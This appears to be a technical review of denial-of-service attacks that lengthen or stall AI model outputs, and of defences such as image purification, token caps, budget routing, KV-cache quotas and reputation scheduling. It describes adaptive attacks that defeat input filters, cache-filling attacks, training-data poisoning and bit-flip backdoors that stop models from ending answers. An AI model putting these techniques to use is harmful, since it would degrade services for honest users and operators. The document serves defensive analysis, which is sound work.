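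An attack's extra computation builds up differently in object detectors and vision-language models. A phantom box needs support from the image, so a purifier that removes nine-tenths of the attacker's pattern should remove most of the boxes. A loop of generated text can sustain itself, so the answer may still run to the output cap if the remaining tenth is enough to start one. But a purifier that prevents the first few repetitions could also prevent the whole loop. Tests on detectors cannot show which outcome is more common.

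Purification also adds processing time to every request. *LightPure* (2024), which presents a faster purifier for phones, describes this delay and warns that adding and removing noise can reduce accuracy on clean images. The paper's tests used image classifiers.

Whether the extra processing pays for itself depends on how common attacks are. Let $s$ be the share of requests that are attacks, $A$ the amplification factor and $r$ the share of the extra cost that purification prevents. If purifying an image costs a fraction $c$ of an ordinary request, it saves resources on average only when

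$$s\,r\,(A-1)>c$$

If one request in 1,000 is an attack, each attack uses 25 times the compute of an ordinary request, and purification prevents 90 per cent of the extra compute, the purifier saves compute overall only if it uses less than about 2.2 per cent of the compute of an ordinary request. That is a demanding target for a method that runs a neural network repeatedly. An operator might still accept a net increase in compute to avoid an outage, or switch purification on only when answers start getting longer across the service.

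### Attacks designed around the filter

The attackers in all these tests prepared their images without considering the defence. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that take it into account. (Zonghua Gu also led the survey.) The target was an image classifier split between a small model on a device and a larger one in the cloud. The device answers when the gap between its two highest class probabilities is at least 0.72 and otherwise sends the image to the cloud. An image given probabilities of 0.80 for dog and 0.05 for wolf stays on the device, while one given 0.60 and 0.30 goes to the cloud.

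The attack alters images to shrink this gap. With full access to the small model and a pixel limit of 8, it increased the share of 1,000 test images sent to the cloud from 46.3 to 99.9 per cent. The team then put twelve defences in front of the small model, using different settings of six transformations: JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, random noise, a median filter, random resizing with padding, and fewer colour levels combined with a median filter.

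Even attacks prepared without knowledge of the defence mostly succeeded. The strongest JPEG setting worked best, but it still let 85.6 per cent of attacked images go to the cloud. Reducing the number of colour levels could hardly have helped much by itself, because the strictest setting kept 32 levels, about 8 values apart, so a change of 8 almost always moved a pixel to a different level.

When the attacks took the transformation into account, at least 99.8 per cent of images went to the cloud under all twelve settings. Random transformations did not help, because the attacker can look for changes that work across many random outcomes. Rounding did not help either, because although it makes the effect of a small pixel change hard to calculate exactly, an approximation was good enough. DefQ, an earlier defence for similar systems, relied on the expectation that such obstacles would withstand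 adaptive attacks.

The transformations also lowered the small model's accuracy on clean images, which was 73.1 per cent without a defence, by up to 6.1 percentage points. They made the model less confident too, so up to 7.5 percentage points more of the clean images went to the cloud. At worst, a defence meant to reduce cloud traffic increased the traffic from honest users by about 16 per cent.

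An LVLM may be harder to attack through a filter than this classifier. GateDrain only has to make the small model unsure, and it sent nearly every image to the cloud with pixel changes of half a unit, one-sixteenth of what the main test allowed. It therefore had ample room to make larger changes to overcome a transformation. Attacks on LVLMs seem to have less room. Luo and colleagues' attack was much weaker when pixel changes were limited to 2 units than to 8, and Hidden Tail had almost no effect at 8.

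ChronoPatch would adapt to a filter just as it would to a repetition penalty, because its search would measure answer lengths with the filter in place. Random resizing would hinder the attacker more, because the same image could produce answers of different lengths and might have to be sent several times. Xing and colleagues do not report repeating the search with any of the four transformations applied. Their figures therefore describe images made before the filter was added, which is the easiest case for the defender.

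An attacker may not need to alter an image. In Gu and colleagues' system, almost half of the ordinary images already went to the cloud, so an attacker who drew eight at random would have a 99 per cent chance of finding one to submit. With an LVLM, an attacker could submit a photograph of a dense page of text and ask for a transcription. The photograph contains no hidden pattern for compression or purification to remove. The written text used to slow down robots presents a similar problem, because a filter mild enough to keep road signs legible will keep the attacker's text legible too.

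### Small print

Among benign inputs, these filters are likely to harm documents most, because a few pixels can change a document's meaning. A median filter, for example, replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine pixels in a three-by-three square around it. A black line one pixel wide fills at most three of the nine, so the middle value is white and the line vanishes. A decimal point two pixels wide and two high fills at most four, so it vanishes too. An invoice for 12.50 then appears to be for 1250, and the model can read out that amount without any sign of an error.

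Other filters damage text in different ways. Blurring can merge neighbouring letters, and reducing the number of colour levels can turn pale grey print white. Shrinking a page can make its footnotes unreadable. Because a purifier uses a generative model, it might also replace an unclear digit with a sharp but wrong one.

Neither Xing and colleagues nor GateDrain measured this harm. Xing and colleagues recorded the length and timing of picture descriptions, and GateDrain recorded how often a classifier named the right object in very small images. An operator who processes receipts or contracts would need to compare reading errors on real documents with and without the filter.

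Exempting documents from the filter would protect their text, but an attacker could then evade the filter by adding an alteration to a scanned page. A better compromise might be to filter images only where fine detail does not matter, as in a service that writes short captions for holiday photographs. The service, not the user, would have to decide which requests qualify.

### When the fault is in the model

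Input filters do not help if an attacker has tampered with the model itself. They can poison the training data so that the model learns not to end its answers, or change the stored weights directly. Gu and colleagues note in their survey that the fault may then affect every request, including those with ordinary images. They describe a poisoning attack on text models that had a 100 per cent success rate with less than 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, and that persisted after later safety training. Another attack, BitHydra, stops a model from ending its answers normally by flipping one to four bits in its stored weights, though this requires access to the hardware or to a program running on the same machine.

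A filter might destroy a backdoor trigger made of faint pixels, but it would probably preserve visible reflections like those used in the attack on driving models.

An operator can look for tampering by comparing the model's weights with a trusted copy, or by regularly running a fixed set of clean images and checking whether the answers have become longer. The comparison misses poisoning that happened before the trusted copy was made, and clean images will not activate a backdoor. Removing the fault may require expensive retraining. Until then, a token limit enforced outside the model still cuts off overlong answers, whether the cause is an altered image, poisoned data or a flipped bit.

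## Hard limits on a single request

The software that runs a model can enforce an output cap by counting the tokens the model generates and ending the answer when the count reaches the cap. The cap applies to every request, so an attacker gains nothing by making an altered image look harmless. Attackers can study a detector's mistakes and learn to exploit them, as Gu and colleagues point out, but they cannot change how much a cap restricts honest users, because the operator chooses the cap.

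The guarantee covers the number of decoding steps but not how long each step takes. A time limit would cap the total time, but on a busy server it would also cut off ordinary answers that were slow only because of the load.

### How much room a cap leaves

An attack can multiply an answer's length by at most $M/L$, the cap divided by the normal length. LLaVA-7B's normal answers averaged 40 tokens in the RECITE tests by Gao and colleagues, so a cap of 2,048 tokens limits the factor to about 51. A cap of 256 would have limited it to 6.4.

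Commercial models allow much longer answers. OpenAI's documentation page for its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a maximum of 128,000 output tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same maximum for all four models it compares, and Google's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* page lists 65,536.

| Output cap | Ceiling for a 40-token caption | Ceiling for a 400-token description |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 6.4 | Description cut off |
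| 2,048 | 51 | 5.1 |
| 65,536 | 1,638 | 164 |
| 128,000 | 3,200 | 320 |

OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, a 40-token caption costs $0.002, and an answer that reached the 128,000-token limit would cost $6.40.

No published attack has come close to the provider's maximum output length on a commercial service. ChronoPatch made GPT-5's answers less than twice as long, and the longest average in the LingoLoop tests, 23,845 tokens, came from a small open model. But an operator who relies on the provider's maximum is assuming that attacks won't improve. Applications can set a lower cap, but the setting is optional in Vercel's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a guide for developers who use the model through Vercel's service. A developer who leaves it out of a captioning tool probably allows outputs more than a thousand times the normal length.

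Generous limits are also common in translation models. Gu and colleagues cite a count of 1,455 public models, of which 1,370 had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far above their typical output.

### The case against a low cap

In the appendix to the Verbose Images paper, Gao and colleagues argue that limiting answer length is not a feasible defence. In their example, MiniGPT-4 describes the same photograph in 10 tokens when the user asks for one sentence and in 223 when the user asks for details. Since users want both kinds of answer, providers have to set a high limit, and an attack can then lengthen answers up to that limit. Gao and colleagues add that providers keep raising their limits, and cite 8,192 tokens for GPT-4-turbo; GPT-6 Astra's limit is almost 16 times that.

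Caps did fairly well in one test in the same appendix. The team attacked BLIP-2 under four caps, using MS-COCO photographs whose normal captions averaged 8 or 9 tokens.

| Cap | Average length under attack | Response time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 62 tokens | 2.3 s | 91 J |
| 256 | 109 tokens | 4.0 s | 164 J |
| 512 | 227 tokens | 8.0 s | 322 J |
| 1,024 | 418 tokens | 13.9 s | 586 J |

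Lowering the output cap from 1,024 to 128 tokens cut the energy used to generate an attacked caption by 85 per cent, while ordinary captions stayed at about 8 tokens. The average lengths under attack were all below half the cap because the attack tended to produce either very long answers or short ones.

A low cap also makes the attack less efficient. Making one altered image for BLIP-2 took about 67,200 joules. Under a cap of 512, processing that image uses about 306 joules more than processing a clean one, so the operator's extra energy use exceeds the attacker's after about 220 uses. Under a cap of 128, it would take about 870 uses, assuming the image takes as much energy to make. An attacker who wants to bring down a competitor's service may be willing to use that much energy.

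The argument in the appendix is therefore about honest users, and it is strong for some of them. Suppose a printed page takes 700 tokens to transcribe. A cap of 256 tokens would end the transcription a little over a third of the way down the page, and a cap of 2,048 would end it near the bottom of the third page of a contract. An invoice might lose its total, which is usually on the last line. Software that expects a complete table may reject a truncated one, and a user who sends the request again doubles the computation.

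Gu and colleagues warn that token caps do the most harm to difficult but valid requests. They add that a cap replaces a delay with an incomplete answer, so anyone who tests a cap should report how often it cuts answers off. An operator can estimate this beforehand from the lengths of past answers. Answers of 2,000 tokens were very rare in the text conversations that Yu and colleagues examined, but they would be much more common on a service that transcribes documents.

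### Different caps for different tasks

MiniGPT-4's two descriptions also suggest a way to avoid the problem. The user's request indicates roughly how long the answer should be, so a service can give each task its own cap. The figures below are invented, but the lengths are plausible.

| Task | Normal length | Cap for the task | Ceiling | Ceiling if all tasks share a cap of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
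| One-sentence caption | 40 | 128 | 3.2 | 102 |
| Question about a chart | 150 | 512 | 3.4 | 27 |
| Transcription of a page | 700 | 4,096 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

Separate caps for each task are most useful against an attacker who leaves an altered image on a website for someone else's captioning tool to find. This attacker cannot choose the task, so the image can trigger at most 128 tokens of output. An attacker who sends his own requests can ask for a transcription, which has a cap of 4,096 tokens. A shop that only needs captions should therefore fix the task in its own software rather than let customers' requests determine it.

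A service can also predict a budget for each request. Gu and colleagues describe token-budget-aware pool routing, which estimates how many tokens a request will need and sends it to a group of servers configured for that length. Configuring every server for the longest possible request cuts the number of requests each can handle at once by a factor of 4 to 8. Gu and colleagues prefer budgets that adapt to a request's difficulty, because a fixed budget may cut off an answer that needs to be long.

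However, the predictor is itself a new target for attackers. If it takes the image as input, an altered image might cause it to grant a large budget. A predictor that uses only the prompt avoids this problem, but for a given prompt it sets the same budget whether the page has ten words or a thousand. Nobody seems to have tested these predictors against altered images. An operator who uses one still needs a fixed cap on the budget in case the prediction is far too high.

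### Limiting the work before it happens

A limit saves computation only if it takes effect before the computation runs. Gu and colleagues distinguish an admission cap, which limits the work that enters an expensive stage, from an emission cap, which limits the results that leave it.

Monteuuis and colleagues also tested a limit on the number of boxes an object detector returns. When they reduced the limit from 300 to 10, the detector returned 6 to 8 boxes under attack. But the software applies this limit after non-maximum suppression (NMS), so it can save work only in later stages.

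TrackShield, a defence for software that follows objects from one video frame to the next, limits how many objects reach the computationally intensive matching step. Each limit is set at the 99th percentile of normal use. Under attack, these limits alone reduced tracking time from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds. Gu and colleagues describe another cap that removed nearly all of an attack's slowdown on one detector but also discarded 58 per cent of the detections in clean images.

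For decoding, the two kinds of cap are equivalent, because each output token takes one step. But a limit saves no decoding if it is applied after generation, as when an application waits for the whole answer and then displays only the first 100 words.

### Pixels, pictures and frames

Since an output cap does not limit prefill, the operator also has to limit the image's size before it reaches the encoder. If a model produces one visual token for every 28 by 28 pixel square, a 224 by 224 image becomes 64 tokens and an 896 by 896 image becomes 1,024. In the energy measurements on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, prefill's share of the energy rose from 6 to 54 per cent between these two sizes. If the rest of the request used the same energy both times, prefill energy rose about 18-fold.

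File size is a poor guide to how many visual tokens an image will produce. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives an input limit of 500 mebibytes for one way of calling the model, but a plain white image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels can compress to less than one mebibyte. If the model in the example processed that image at full size, it would produce about 127,000 visual tokens. The operator should therefore check the image's dimensions, which a program can usually read from the start of the file without decompressing the rest.

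Separate limits on resolution and on the number of images can still allow too much, because the two multiply. For $k$ images or video frames of $w$ by $h$ pixels, with one token per square of side $p$, the number of visual tokens is

$$V = k\,\frac{w\,h}{p^2}$$

A ten-minute video at one frame per second has 600 frames. At 224 by 224 pixels per frame, they become 38,400 tokens, and at 448 by 448 they become 153,600. An operator can set a single limit on $V$ and let the user choose between sharper frames and more frames within it.

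These limits make models miss details in honest users' requests. For example, if a model receives one frame every five seconds, an event that lasts two seconds has only a 40 per cent chance of appearing in a frame.

Providers' own input limits are too high to give much protection. OpenAI accepts up to 922,000 input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and charges $10 per million, or $20 per million for prompts over 272,000 tokens. A prompt of the maximum size therefore costs $18.44, nearly three times as much as the longest possible answer to a short prompt. A shop that forwards customers' uploads to the model and limits only the output is still exposed to this larger input cost.

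### When a longer answer becomes a late one

An attack that makes decoding 30 times as long does not make the whole request 30 times as long, because the other stages take the same time as before. If decoding normally takes a share $f$ of the total time and the attack multiplies it by $A$, Gu and colleagues give the factor for the whole request as

$$A_{\text{total}} = 1 + f(A-1)$$

With decoding at 90 per cent of the normal time, a 30-fold amplification makes the whole request 27.1 times as long.

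The same formula shows when an answer will be late. If a request normally takes time $T$ and has to finish within $D$, it misses the deadline when

$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}$$

For a deadline of five times the normal latency, the threshold is about 5.4. An operator can choose a cap that keeps the ceiling $M/L$ below this threshold. A service with 40-token captions would need a cap of at most 217 tokens. A cap of 256 would allow decoding to take 6.4 times as long as normal and the whole request 5.9 times, exceeding the deadline.

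The answer depends heavily on $f$. If decoding took only 46 per cent of the time, the same 30-fold amplification would make the request 14.3 times as long, and the cap could rise to 387 tokens. Gu and colleagues describe an even larger gap between the slowdown of one stage and that of the whole system in SlowTrack, an attack on the camera systems of self-driving cars. It made the tracking stage 454 times as slow on average, but the whole camera system only 28 times as slow. By the formula, tracking normally takes about 6 per cent of the system's processing time.

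The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that nothing else changes. On a busy server, requests also wait in a queue, and each token takes slightly longer as the answer grows. The operator should therefore set the cap somewhat below 217.

### Asking the model to be brief

Developers have other ways to shorten answers. They designed most of them to save money on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Gu and colleagues rank these methods by the strength of their guarantee.

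| Control | Example | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced cap | A token limit applied during decoding | A maximum that the operator sets |
| Statistical stopping rule | Conformal Thinking, which stops when the model seems confident or unlikely to benefit from more work | A statistical bound, under stated assumptions |
| Learned brevity | CoT-Valve, which cut reasoning on a set of maths problems from 741 to 225 tokens | Nothing beyond the reductions seen in tests |
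| Instruction to be brief | Concise CoT, which made responses about 48 per cent shorter | Nothing, since the model may ignore it |

Developers usually calibrate a statistical rule on sample requests. Its guarantee holds only if later requests resemble those samples, and an attacker has an incentive to send one that doesn't. CoT-Valve changes the model's weights, so a user cannot remove it the way he could remove an instruction from a prompt. But an altered image might still override the learned behaviour, and Gu and colleagues note that these methods still need testing against adaptive attacks. The effort settings on commercial models are not hard limits either. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* recommends lower effort levels to reduce token use, but only the separate limit of 65,536 tokens caps it.

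The survey classifies budget routing inconsistently. One table lists it with enforced caps, but the text later describes it as lowering expected resource use without bounding the worst case. The later description is right unless the servers also stop any request that exceeds its budget.

The weaker methods can still make a cap more effective. CoT-Valve shortened normal reasoning by 70 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 per cent. If the longest legitimate answers shrank in the same proportion, the operator could lower the cap by 70 per cent without cutting off more legitimate answers. An attacker could then waste far fewer tokens, although the ratio $M/L$ would stay the same.

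### Tokens the user never sees

A cap works only if it counts every token the model generates, including those the user never sees. Under the Hidden Tail attack, a cap that counted only the displayed text would have missed nine-tenths of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's output. Reasoning tokens raise the same problem on ordinary requests, because many services hide some or all of them.

Vercel states that reasoning tokens count toward the output cap for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This matters more as reasoning becomes harder to turn off. Anthropic lists reasoning as always on for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

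Counting reasoning tokens as output lowers the amplification ceiling. If a model writes 300 tokens of reasoning before a 40-token caption, its normal output is 340 tokens, and a cap of 2,048 allows a factor of 6 instead of the 51 it would allow for the caption alone. Reasoning also makes a low cap riskier. Under a cap of 256, this model would use all its tokens on reasoning and return no caption. An operator can avoid this by limiting the reasoning separately and reserving the rest of the budget for the answer, if the software allows it.

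### Agents and the cost of many small steps

An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to complete a task, often using tools such as a web browser between calls. A cap on each call does not limit the number of calls. An agent that makes 50 calls, each capped at 1,000 output tokens, can generate 50,000 tokens. If each call also reads the output of all the earlier ones, the agent can process another 1,225,000 tokens as input, although caching can reduce the computation needed for some of that input.

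The total grows faster when agents can start other agents. If each call leads to three more, the total reaches 364 calls five rounds after the first, and each call can stay within its own limit. Gu and colleagues report attacks on agents in which a single message multiplied the work by about 100.

A low cap can increase the number of calls. An agent that receives a truncated answer may retry automatically, and if the altered image is still in the input, the next answer is likely to reach the cap too. With a cap of 256 tokens, the original call and five retries would generate 1,536 tokens without producing a usable answer.

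The operator therefore needs a single resource limit for the whole task, covering the input and output of every call, retry and additional agent. TrackShield shows the risk of leaving a stage out. In a version of the tracker with an extra step for recognising objects again, the limits on matching held, but tracking still took 10.94 seconds under attack. The extra step, which had no limit, took 10.85 of those seconds. Gu and colleagues found no defence shown to limit the resources an attack consumes across a whole system of this kind.

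Running out of budget can also do more harm when a model is acting as an agent than when it is captioning an image. An agent that stops halfway may have booked the flight but not the hotel. Its developer has to decide beforehand whether the agent should undo what it has done, or reserve a small part of the budget to report where it stopped and ask the user for permission to continue.

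## Protecting other users of a shared service

A per-task budget limits what one customer can use, but a server handles many customers at once and can run out of capacity even without an attacker. The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose service ran out of capacity after its launch. Traffic was heavy, and the operators had underestimated how much computation the model's reasoning would need.

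Other users notice the wait before an answer begins (time to first token) and the pace at which it then appears (time per output token). An amplification factor measures neither for other users, because it compares an attacked request only with a clean version of the same request.

### How requests share a GPU

Suppose a GPU is processing a batch of 15 captions of 40 tokens each and one answer that an attack has lengthened to 2,048 tokens, and each decoding step takes 20 milliseconds. With static batching, the older method, new requests wait until every answer in the batch has finished, which takes 41 seconds. With continuous batching, the scheduler can change the batch after every step, so new requests can take the captions' places after 0.8 seconds.

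Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, measured how well continuous batching protects other users. They ran the text model Qwen3-8B on vLLM, a widely used serving program, with 16 requests in a batch. Between 50 and 75 per cent of the requests came from LoopLLM, an attack that makes text models repeat themselves. Other users' time to first token rose by only about 3 to 5.7 per cent, and their time per output token by about 7 per cent.

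The team also derives a bound on the delay a hostile request can cause when the server has free memory and free places in the batch. The request lengthens another user's average wait by at most its own prefill time divided by the number of places. For a prefill of 100 milliseconds and 16 places, the bound is about 6 milliseconds, however long the answer becomes. If a large image took two seconds to process before decoding, the bound would be 125 milliseconds.

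The bound no longer holds once the batch is full. In the example above, one attacked request every 2.5 seconds would be enough to occupy all 16 places.

### When the cache runs out

Memory can run out before the places in the batch do. For each token of a request, the KV cache needs

$$m = 2\,n_{\text{layers}}\,n_{\text{heads}}\,d\,s$$

bytes, where $n_{\text{heads}}$ is the number of key-value heads per layer, $d$ the count of numbers each head stores and $s$ the bytes per number. The 2 stands for the key and the value. A model with 36 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs about 147 kilobytes per token, so 26 gigabytes of cache hold about 176,000 tokens.

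An ordinary caption request with 582 input tokens, most of them from the image, and 40 output tokens takes up 622 tokens of cache. The cache can hold 283 of these requests, but only 67 attacked requests whose answers have grown to 2,048 tokens. Attacked requests also hold their memory for much longer. Summed over every decoding step, the cache used by an attacked request is about 137 times that of an ordinary one, although its answer is only 51 times as long.

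By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If the next request needs more memory than is free, it waits, and so do all the requests behind it, including other users' short requests that would fit. If the running requests outgrow the memory, the scheduler interrupts the newest one and discards its cache, so vLLM later has to process that request's prompt and partial answer again.

Wang and colleagues designed an attack that keeps the cache nearly full so that this blocking and interruption continue. They compared it with three attacks that only lengthen answers. The table shows other users' average time to first token on vLLM, in seconds, for three text models.

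| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Cache attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 |

Attacks on length can greatly delay other users, although the paper's abstract calls them largely ineffective against modern serving systems. In the paper's own tests, ExtendAttack made other users of the DeepSeek model wait about 166 times as long as usual, longer than under the plain-text version of the cache attack shown here. Engorgio barely affected these waits and caused no interruptions on any model, while the other attacks caused between 89 and 3,414. Long answers seem fairly harmless to other users until the cache fills up.

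Delays are also uneven across users, which an average doesn't show. Under the LoopLLM attack, users of Qwen3-8B waited 1.8 seconds on average, but one in a hundred waited 58 seconds or more.

The delay to other users can depend more on the serving program than on the attack. Engorgio did not delay other users of Gemma3-12B on vLLM, but in a separate test on SGLang, another serving program, other users waited 201 seconds on average. Wang and colleagues attribute SGLang's weakness to how it reserves memory. When it admits a request, it sets aside room for the longest answer the request allows, up to 4,096 tokens. If they are right, a captioning service could reduce the problem by capping answers at 128 tokens, since SGLang would then reserve much less memory.

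The amplification factors given earlier for image attacks describe single requests, so they can help an operator estimate the resources used by one attacked request. To estimate the delay for other users, the operator also needs to know how full the batch and cache already are and what the scheduler does when they fill up.

### How PD3F ranks users

One way to protect other users is to serve customers less often when their requests use a lot of computation. In *PD3F*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined this with a method for ending long answers. They built the defence for text models and tested it on six of them, using simulated queues on local servers. Zhang and Wang also led the 2026 survey.

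When a request finishes, the software records its running time $T$, peak GPU utilisation $G$, peak memory, input length and output length $L_{\text{out}}$. It then calculates a Resource Index with two parts. The consumption index compares the request with the average benign one:

$$I_c=\frac{\sqrt{T^2+G^2+L_{\text{out}}^2}}{\sqrt{\bar T^2+\bar G^2+\bar L_{\text{out}}^2}}$$

If benign requests average 5 seconds, 90 per cent utilisation and 200 tokens, a request that takes 50 seconds at 95 per cent utilisation and outputs 2,000 tokens has an index of 9.1. Output length almost entirely determines this result, because it is the largest number and the formula does not put the three measurements on a common scale.

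The tendency index compares the proportions of time, memory, input length and output length in a request with those in benign requests. A benign request with twice the usual input and output length keeps roughly the usual proportions, so it scores close to 1. A short prompt with a very long answer scores much lower. The software treats a score as abnormal if it lies too far outside the range of past benign requests.

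Each user has a separate queue and a reputation score, and in each round the server takes requests from the users with the highest scores. If both indices are normal, the user gains $\gamma/I_c$ points, where $\gamma$ is a constant. If only one is normal, the user loses $\gamma$ points, and if both are abnormal, the user loses $\gamma I_c$ points. With $\gamma$ at 1, the sender of the resource-intensive request above would lose 9.1 points. Users who have not been served for a long time gradually regain points, up to their starting score.

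The score also determines when the software starts trying to end an answer. This happens after

$$L_u=L_{\min}+\frac{S_u}{S_0}\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min})$$

tokens, where $S_u$ is the user's score, $S_0$ the starting score, $L_{\max}$ the system's output cap and $L_{\min}$ twice the average benign length. With an average of 200 tokens and a cap of 4,096, a user who has lost half the starting score reaches this point after 2,248 tokens.

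From there, the software raises the score of the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. The increase depends partly on how often the most frequent token has appeared since $L_u$. Even varied text repeats commas, so the increase also applies to answers that do not loop.

The printed formula is doubtful, though, because it multiplies the EOS score by one of the correction terms. If the score is still negative after the other correction, a multiplier of 4 makes it more negative, and the answer becomes less likely to end. Processing times were shorter in the tests, so the code may differ from the formula.

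New users start with the full score, which makes $L_u$ equal to the output cap. The first attack from a new account therefore runs at full length, and the software calculates the index only afterwards. An attacker who can keep opening accounts could avoid most of the penalty.

### The claim of 500 per cent

The main tests had 10 users with 5 requests each. Under AutoDoS, an attack that uses text prompts, PD3F increased the throughput of benign requests by nearly 500 per cent compared with serving requests in order of arrival. The abstract's claim that users' access capacity improved by up to 500 per cent comes from this result.

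The gain over round-robin scheduling, which serves users in turn, was about 200 per cent. This is the more useful comparison because round-robin scheduling already prevents one user's long queue from blocking everyone else, without needing to detect attacks.

The paper defines the benign rate as completed benign requests divided by the time taken to process all requests. If all the benign requests finish under both methods, a sixfold increase in this rate requires the total time to fall to a sixth. Zhang and colleagues report that it fell to about half. The two figures may describe different models or attacks, or some benign requests may not have finished in the comparison run.

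Zhang and colleagues also tested PD3F without an attack. On five of the models, benign throughput was between 5 per cent lower and 24 per cent higher than with first-come, first-served scheduling. On Llama-70B it fell from 0.63 to 0.38, and the same set of requests took two-thirds longer. The team says PD3F preserves normal performance, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama-70B result.

### Adapting PD3F to images

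The method for ending answers would need no information about the image, because an LVLM generates text the same way a text model does. Time, memory and output length also mean the same thing for both. The tendency index would need more work, because input length depends little on what an image shows. LLaVA-1.5, for example, turns every picture into 576 visual tokens, whether it shows a blank wall or a page of small print.

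For example, if a service's average request has 582 input tokens and a 40-token caption, a legitimate 700-token transcription of a page would have a tendency index of only about 0.5, with time measured in seconds and memory in gigabytes. The software would need to know the task, and perhaps estimate how much text the image contains, to judge whether the answer was too long.

Another weakness of the reputation score is that the sender of a harmful image may be innocent. If a shop's captioning tool picks up an altered picture from a website, PD3F would penalise the shop. An operator could keep scores for images or their source websites as well as for accounts. Exact copies of a known image are easy to recognise, but an attacker can avoid an exact match by changing a few pixels.

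### Rate limits, quotas and spending limits

A rate limit can count output tokens instead of requests. An account that sends 60 caption requests a minute normally generates 2,400 output tokens a minute, but almost 123,000 if an attack lengthens every answer to 2,048 tokens. A limit of 10,000 output tokens a minute would allow 250 normal captions or about five answers of 2,048 tokens.

A server cannot know the length of an answer in advance, so it can enforce a strict token limit only by reserving the full output cap when a request starts and returning the unused tokens afterwards. The account could have only four captions in progress at once with a cap of 2,048 tokens, compared with 78 with a cap of 128.

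A quota on cache memory limits each customer's use of the resource that causes the blocking. With a quota of 10 per cent of the 176,000-token cache, a customer could have 28 ordinary caption requests or 6 attacked ones in the cache at once. Wang and colleagues argue that a quota should apply to each person or company rather than to each account, since an attacker can spread requests over several accounts.

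The order of service matters too. Under fair queuing, the scheduler tracks how much work it has done for each user and serves those who have received the least. A user who has received one 2,000-token answer might wait while another receives 50 captions of 40 tokens each. Wang and colleagues expect that either fair queuing or letting small requests pass a blocked large one would remove most of the blocking. They warn that strict fairness can starve honest users with long documents, and that answers already being generated still take up memory and slow decoding for everyone. They leave larger tests of such defences to future work.

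An operator can also isolate groups of users on separate GPUs, for example by processing pictures from unknown websites separately from paying customers' documents. This stops one group from filling another's cache, but it also prevents them from sharing idle capacity. Adding hardware also helps. When Wang and colleagues spread a model over eight GPUs without strengthening the attack, the GPUs had enough memory to neutralise it.

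Spending limits protect the account holder but do little for other users, because an attack can cost too little to reach the limit. Wang and colleagues estimate that each attack in their main vLLM tests cost less than $1.20 in tokens. A spending limit can also help an attacker who wants to stop a service. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, a daily budget of $20 pays for the output of 10,000 captions. About 195 answers of 2,048 tokens would use up that budget, leaving the shop without captions for the rest of the day.

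*Denial of Wallet* (2021) describes the same dilemma in serverless computing, where customers pay for each run of their code. A fixed rate limit can refuse real customers during a busy period. A limit that adapts to recent traffic is vulnerable because an attacker can raise it by slowly increasing their own traffic.

### What a global limit costs honest users

Gu and colleagues measured this trade-off in the GateDrain experiments, where a device sends images it classifies with low confidence to a larger classifier in the cloud. They timed the cloud classifier at 27.4 milliseconds per image on a real GPU, then simulated the queue in front of it.

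A queue becomes much slower as the server approaches full capacity. If a server can complete $\mu$ requests a second and is busy for a share $\rho$ of the time, a standard model of queues gives an average wait of

$$W=\frac{\rho}{\mu(1-\rho)}$$

At 36.5 requests a second, the wait is 47 milliseconds when the server is busy 63 per cent of the time and 364 milliseconds when it is busy 93 per cent of the time. Increasing the load by about half therefore makes the wait nearly eight times as long.

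The simulation showed a similar effect. In one case, the service received 50 requests a second, half of them from attackers, and the attack roughly doubled the computation per hostile request. This raised the 99th-percentile latency for benign requests (the time within which 99% of them finish) from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds. At 30 requests a second, this latency rose by a factor of only 1.6.

The defence gives each sender a store of permits that refills at a fixed rate, and each cloud request uses one. It also reserves part of the queue for authenticated users and serves them first. An optional global limit adds one shared store of permits for all unauthenticated users. When the system refuses a cloud request, the user still gets the small model's answer. The results below are for attackers who spread their requests over 250 identities.

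| Defence | 99th percentile, authenticated users | 99th percentile, all benign users | Honest unauthenticated requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Limit per sender | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority for authenticated users | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Full defence, no global limit | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Full defence with global limit | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

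The limit per sender worked much better when the attackers used 25 identities than when they used 250, because with 250 each identity stayed within the limit. With 25, the limit reduced authenticated users' latency to 252 milliseconds. Priority alone protected authenticated users but made the service worse for everyone else.

Only the global limit made the service fast for both groups, but it refused more than half of the honest unauthenticated requests. The latency figures, including the 85 milliseconds, cover only requests that the cloud accepted. Gu and colleagues estimate that accuracy across all benign requests fell from 89.7 to 85.5 per cent.

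The refusal rate follows almost directly from the traffic. Honest unauthenticated users sent about 6 cloud requests a second and the attackers sent 25, while the shared store issued 14.95 permits a second. The limit applies to both groups alike, so it refuses about 52 per cent of each group's requests. If the attackers doubled their traffic, it would refuse about 73 per cent.

A looser limit of 32 permits a second refused only 3 per cent of these requests, but 99th-percentile latency rose to 1,549 milliseconds across all benign users. For authenticated users it was still 76 milliseconds. An operator whose customers all log in could therefore do without a tight global limit, provided that attackers cannot obtain trusted accounts. A free public service cannot rely on this approach because it has no trusted group of users to prioritise.

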